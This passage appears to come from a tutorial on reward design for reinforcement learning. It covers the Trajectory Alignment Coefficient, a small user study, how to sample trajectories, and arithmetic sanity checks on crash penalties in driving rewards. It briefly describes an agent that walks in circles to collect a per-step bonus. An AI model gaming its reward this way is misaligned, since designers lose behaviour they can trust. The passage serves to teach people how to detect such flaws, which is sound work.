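| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
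| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

The 0.20 average in the group without TAC comes entirely from one participant. The p-value is from a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from TAC. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, gives a p-value of about 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants with TAC rated themselves slightly more experienced in reward design, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.0. This difference was not statistically significant, but groups of five and six are too small to rule out an effect of experience. The result is promising, but a larger study could easily find a much smaller benefit.

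The table also shows that TAC only partly predicts success. All three rewards with a TAC below 0.5 failed completely, so a low score was a reliable warning in this small sample. Among the other eight, success ranged from 0% to 100%. A reward with a TAC of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did.

A reward can rank behaviour correctly and still be hard to learn from. The participant whose reward had a TAC of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and zero weight to everything else. This reward ranks most pairs as the expert does, but it gives the agent no signal until the spacecraft first lands safely, and the trained agents reached the pad only 17% of the time. TAC can help a designer find a reward that ranks behaviour wrongly, but the designer still needs the training curves to find one that is too sparse.

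Since tuning by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also used a program to choose the weights. TAC changes in jumps as pairs switch order, so the program maximised a smooth approximation of it, Soft-TAC, on the expert's 148 preferences. Agents trained on the resulting rewards had an average success rate of 0.70, similar to the 0.63 for rewards that people tuned with TAC. Both were below the 1.00 achieved with the simulator's standard reward, which was carefully designed.

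### Which trajectories to compare

TAC can only detect disagreements about the behaviours in the sample. In the driving example, the reward's fault appears only when the sample includes a risky driver. If the sample had included only a safe trip, a parked car and a crash, the person and the reward would have agreed on all three pairs, and TAC would have been 1.

A similar problem arises with the agent that walked in circles for a bonus of 0.12 per forward step. Going straight to the goal has a discounted return of 10.85, and a 50-step walk that never reaches it has a return of 4.74. A designer who compares only these two gets a TAC of 1. If the designer adds a rollout that circles until the time limit, its return of 11.98 is the highest of the three, but a person would probably rank it last. The two rankings then agree on one pair and disagree on two, so TAC falls to −0.33.

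Muslimani and colleagues suggest choosing trajectories that differ as much as possible, for example by recording agents partly trained on several rewards. It also makes sense to add new rollouts after each training run. Training selects for behaviour with a high return, so it is likely to produce behaviours that the reward overrates, and a sample collected beforehand may not include them.

The number of trajectories matters less than their variety, but a very small sample gives an unreliable score. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty with samples of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories:

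| Trajectories | Possible pairs | Average rank correlation with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that 12 trajectories would put two randomly chosen rewards in the same order as the full set about 91% of the time. That is good enough to reject bad rewards, but not to choose between two that are almost equally good. The 1,200 trajectories came from the same kinds of agent as the smaller samples, so both could have missed some important behaviour without the comparison showing it. A larger task may also need more trajectories than a small grid world.

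### Sanity checks for driving rewards

A few well-chosen comparisons can reveal serious faults without any formal score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed a set of such checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, after examining rewards that other researchers had published. Several of the checks need only the reward function and some simple arithmetic:

- Does the reward rank simple behaviours, such as crashing, staying parked and arriving safely, in the order a person would?
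- How much risk of a crash does it accept in exchange for arriving?
- Does it include shaping that could make a bad policy optimal?
- Can the car collect reward repeatedly without getting anywhere?
- Does it leave out something that people care about, such as the comfort of passengers, or count the same thing twice?

The driving reward from earlier passes the first check, because arriving (10) beats staying parked (0), which beats crashing (−50). The second check asks what probability of crashing would make the reward indifferent between driving and staying parked. If the car crashes with probability p and otherwise arrives, the expected return of driving is

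10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p.

This equals 0, the return for staying parked, when p = 1/6. Any driver who crashes on fewer than one trip in six therefore gets a higher return than a car that stays parked, and almost nobody would consider that ranking acceptable.

The same equation gives the crash penalty that matches the designer's real tolerance for crashes. Suppose the designer would accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips. The return of a crash, C, must then satisfy 10 × 0.9999 + C × 0.0001 = 0, so C is −99,990. The penalty of −50 is about 2,000 times too small. Most people would find it hard to guess the right penalty, but they can usually say whether one crash in six trips is too many.

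This calculation can also find faults that TAC misses. If the designer changes the crash return from −50 to −100, the driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of −1, which is worse than staying parked. TAC for the four options rises from 0.67 to 1. But driving still has a higher expected return than staying parked for any driver who crashes on fewer than one trip in 11.

The check should use the reward that the algorithm receives. If the program clips each trip's reward to between −1 and 1, as in the earlier example, driving earns a higher average reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than half of its trips, whatever crash penalty the designer wrote.

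With a penalty of −99,990, an untrained car that crashes often may learn that staying parked is safest before it learns to drive. The designer could start with a smaller penalty and raise it during training, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their walking robot's fall penalty. The reward then has to pass the check with the final penalty, and the car needs enough training after the last increase for its driving to reflect the final penalty.
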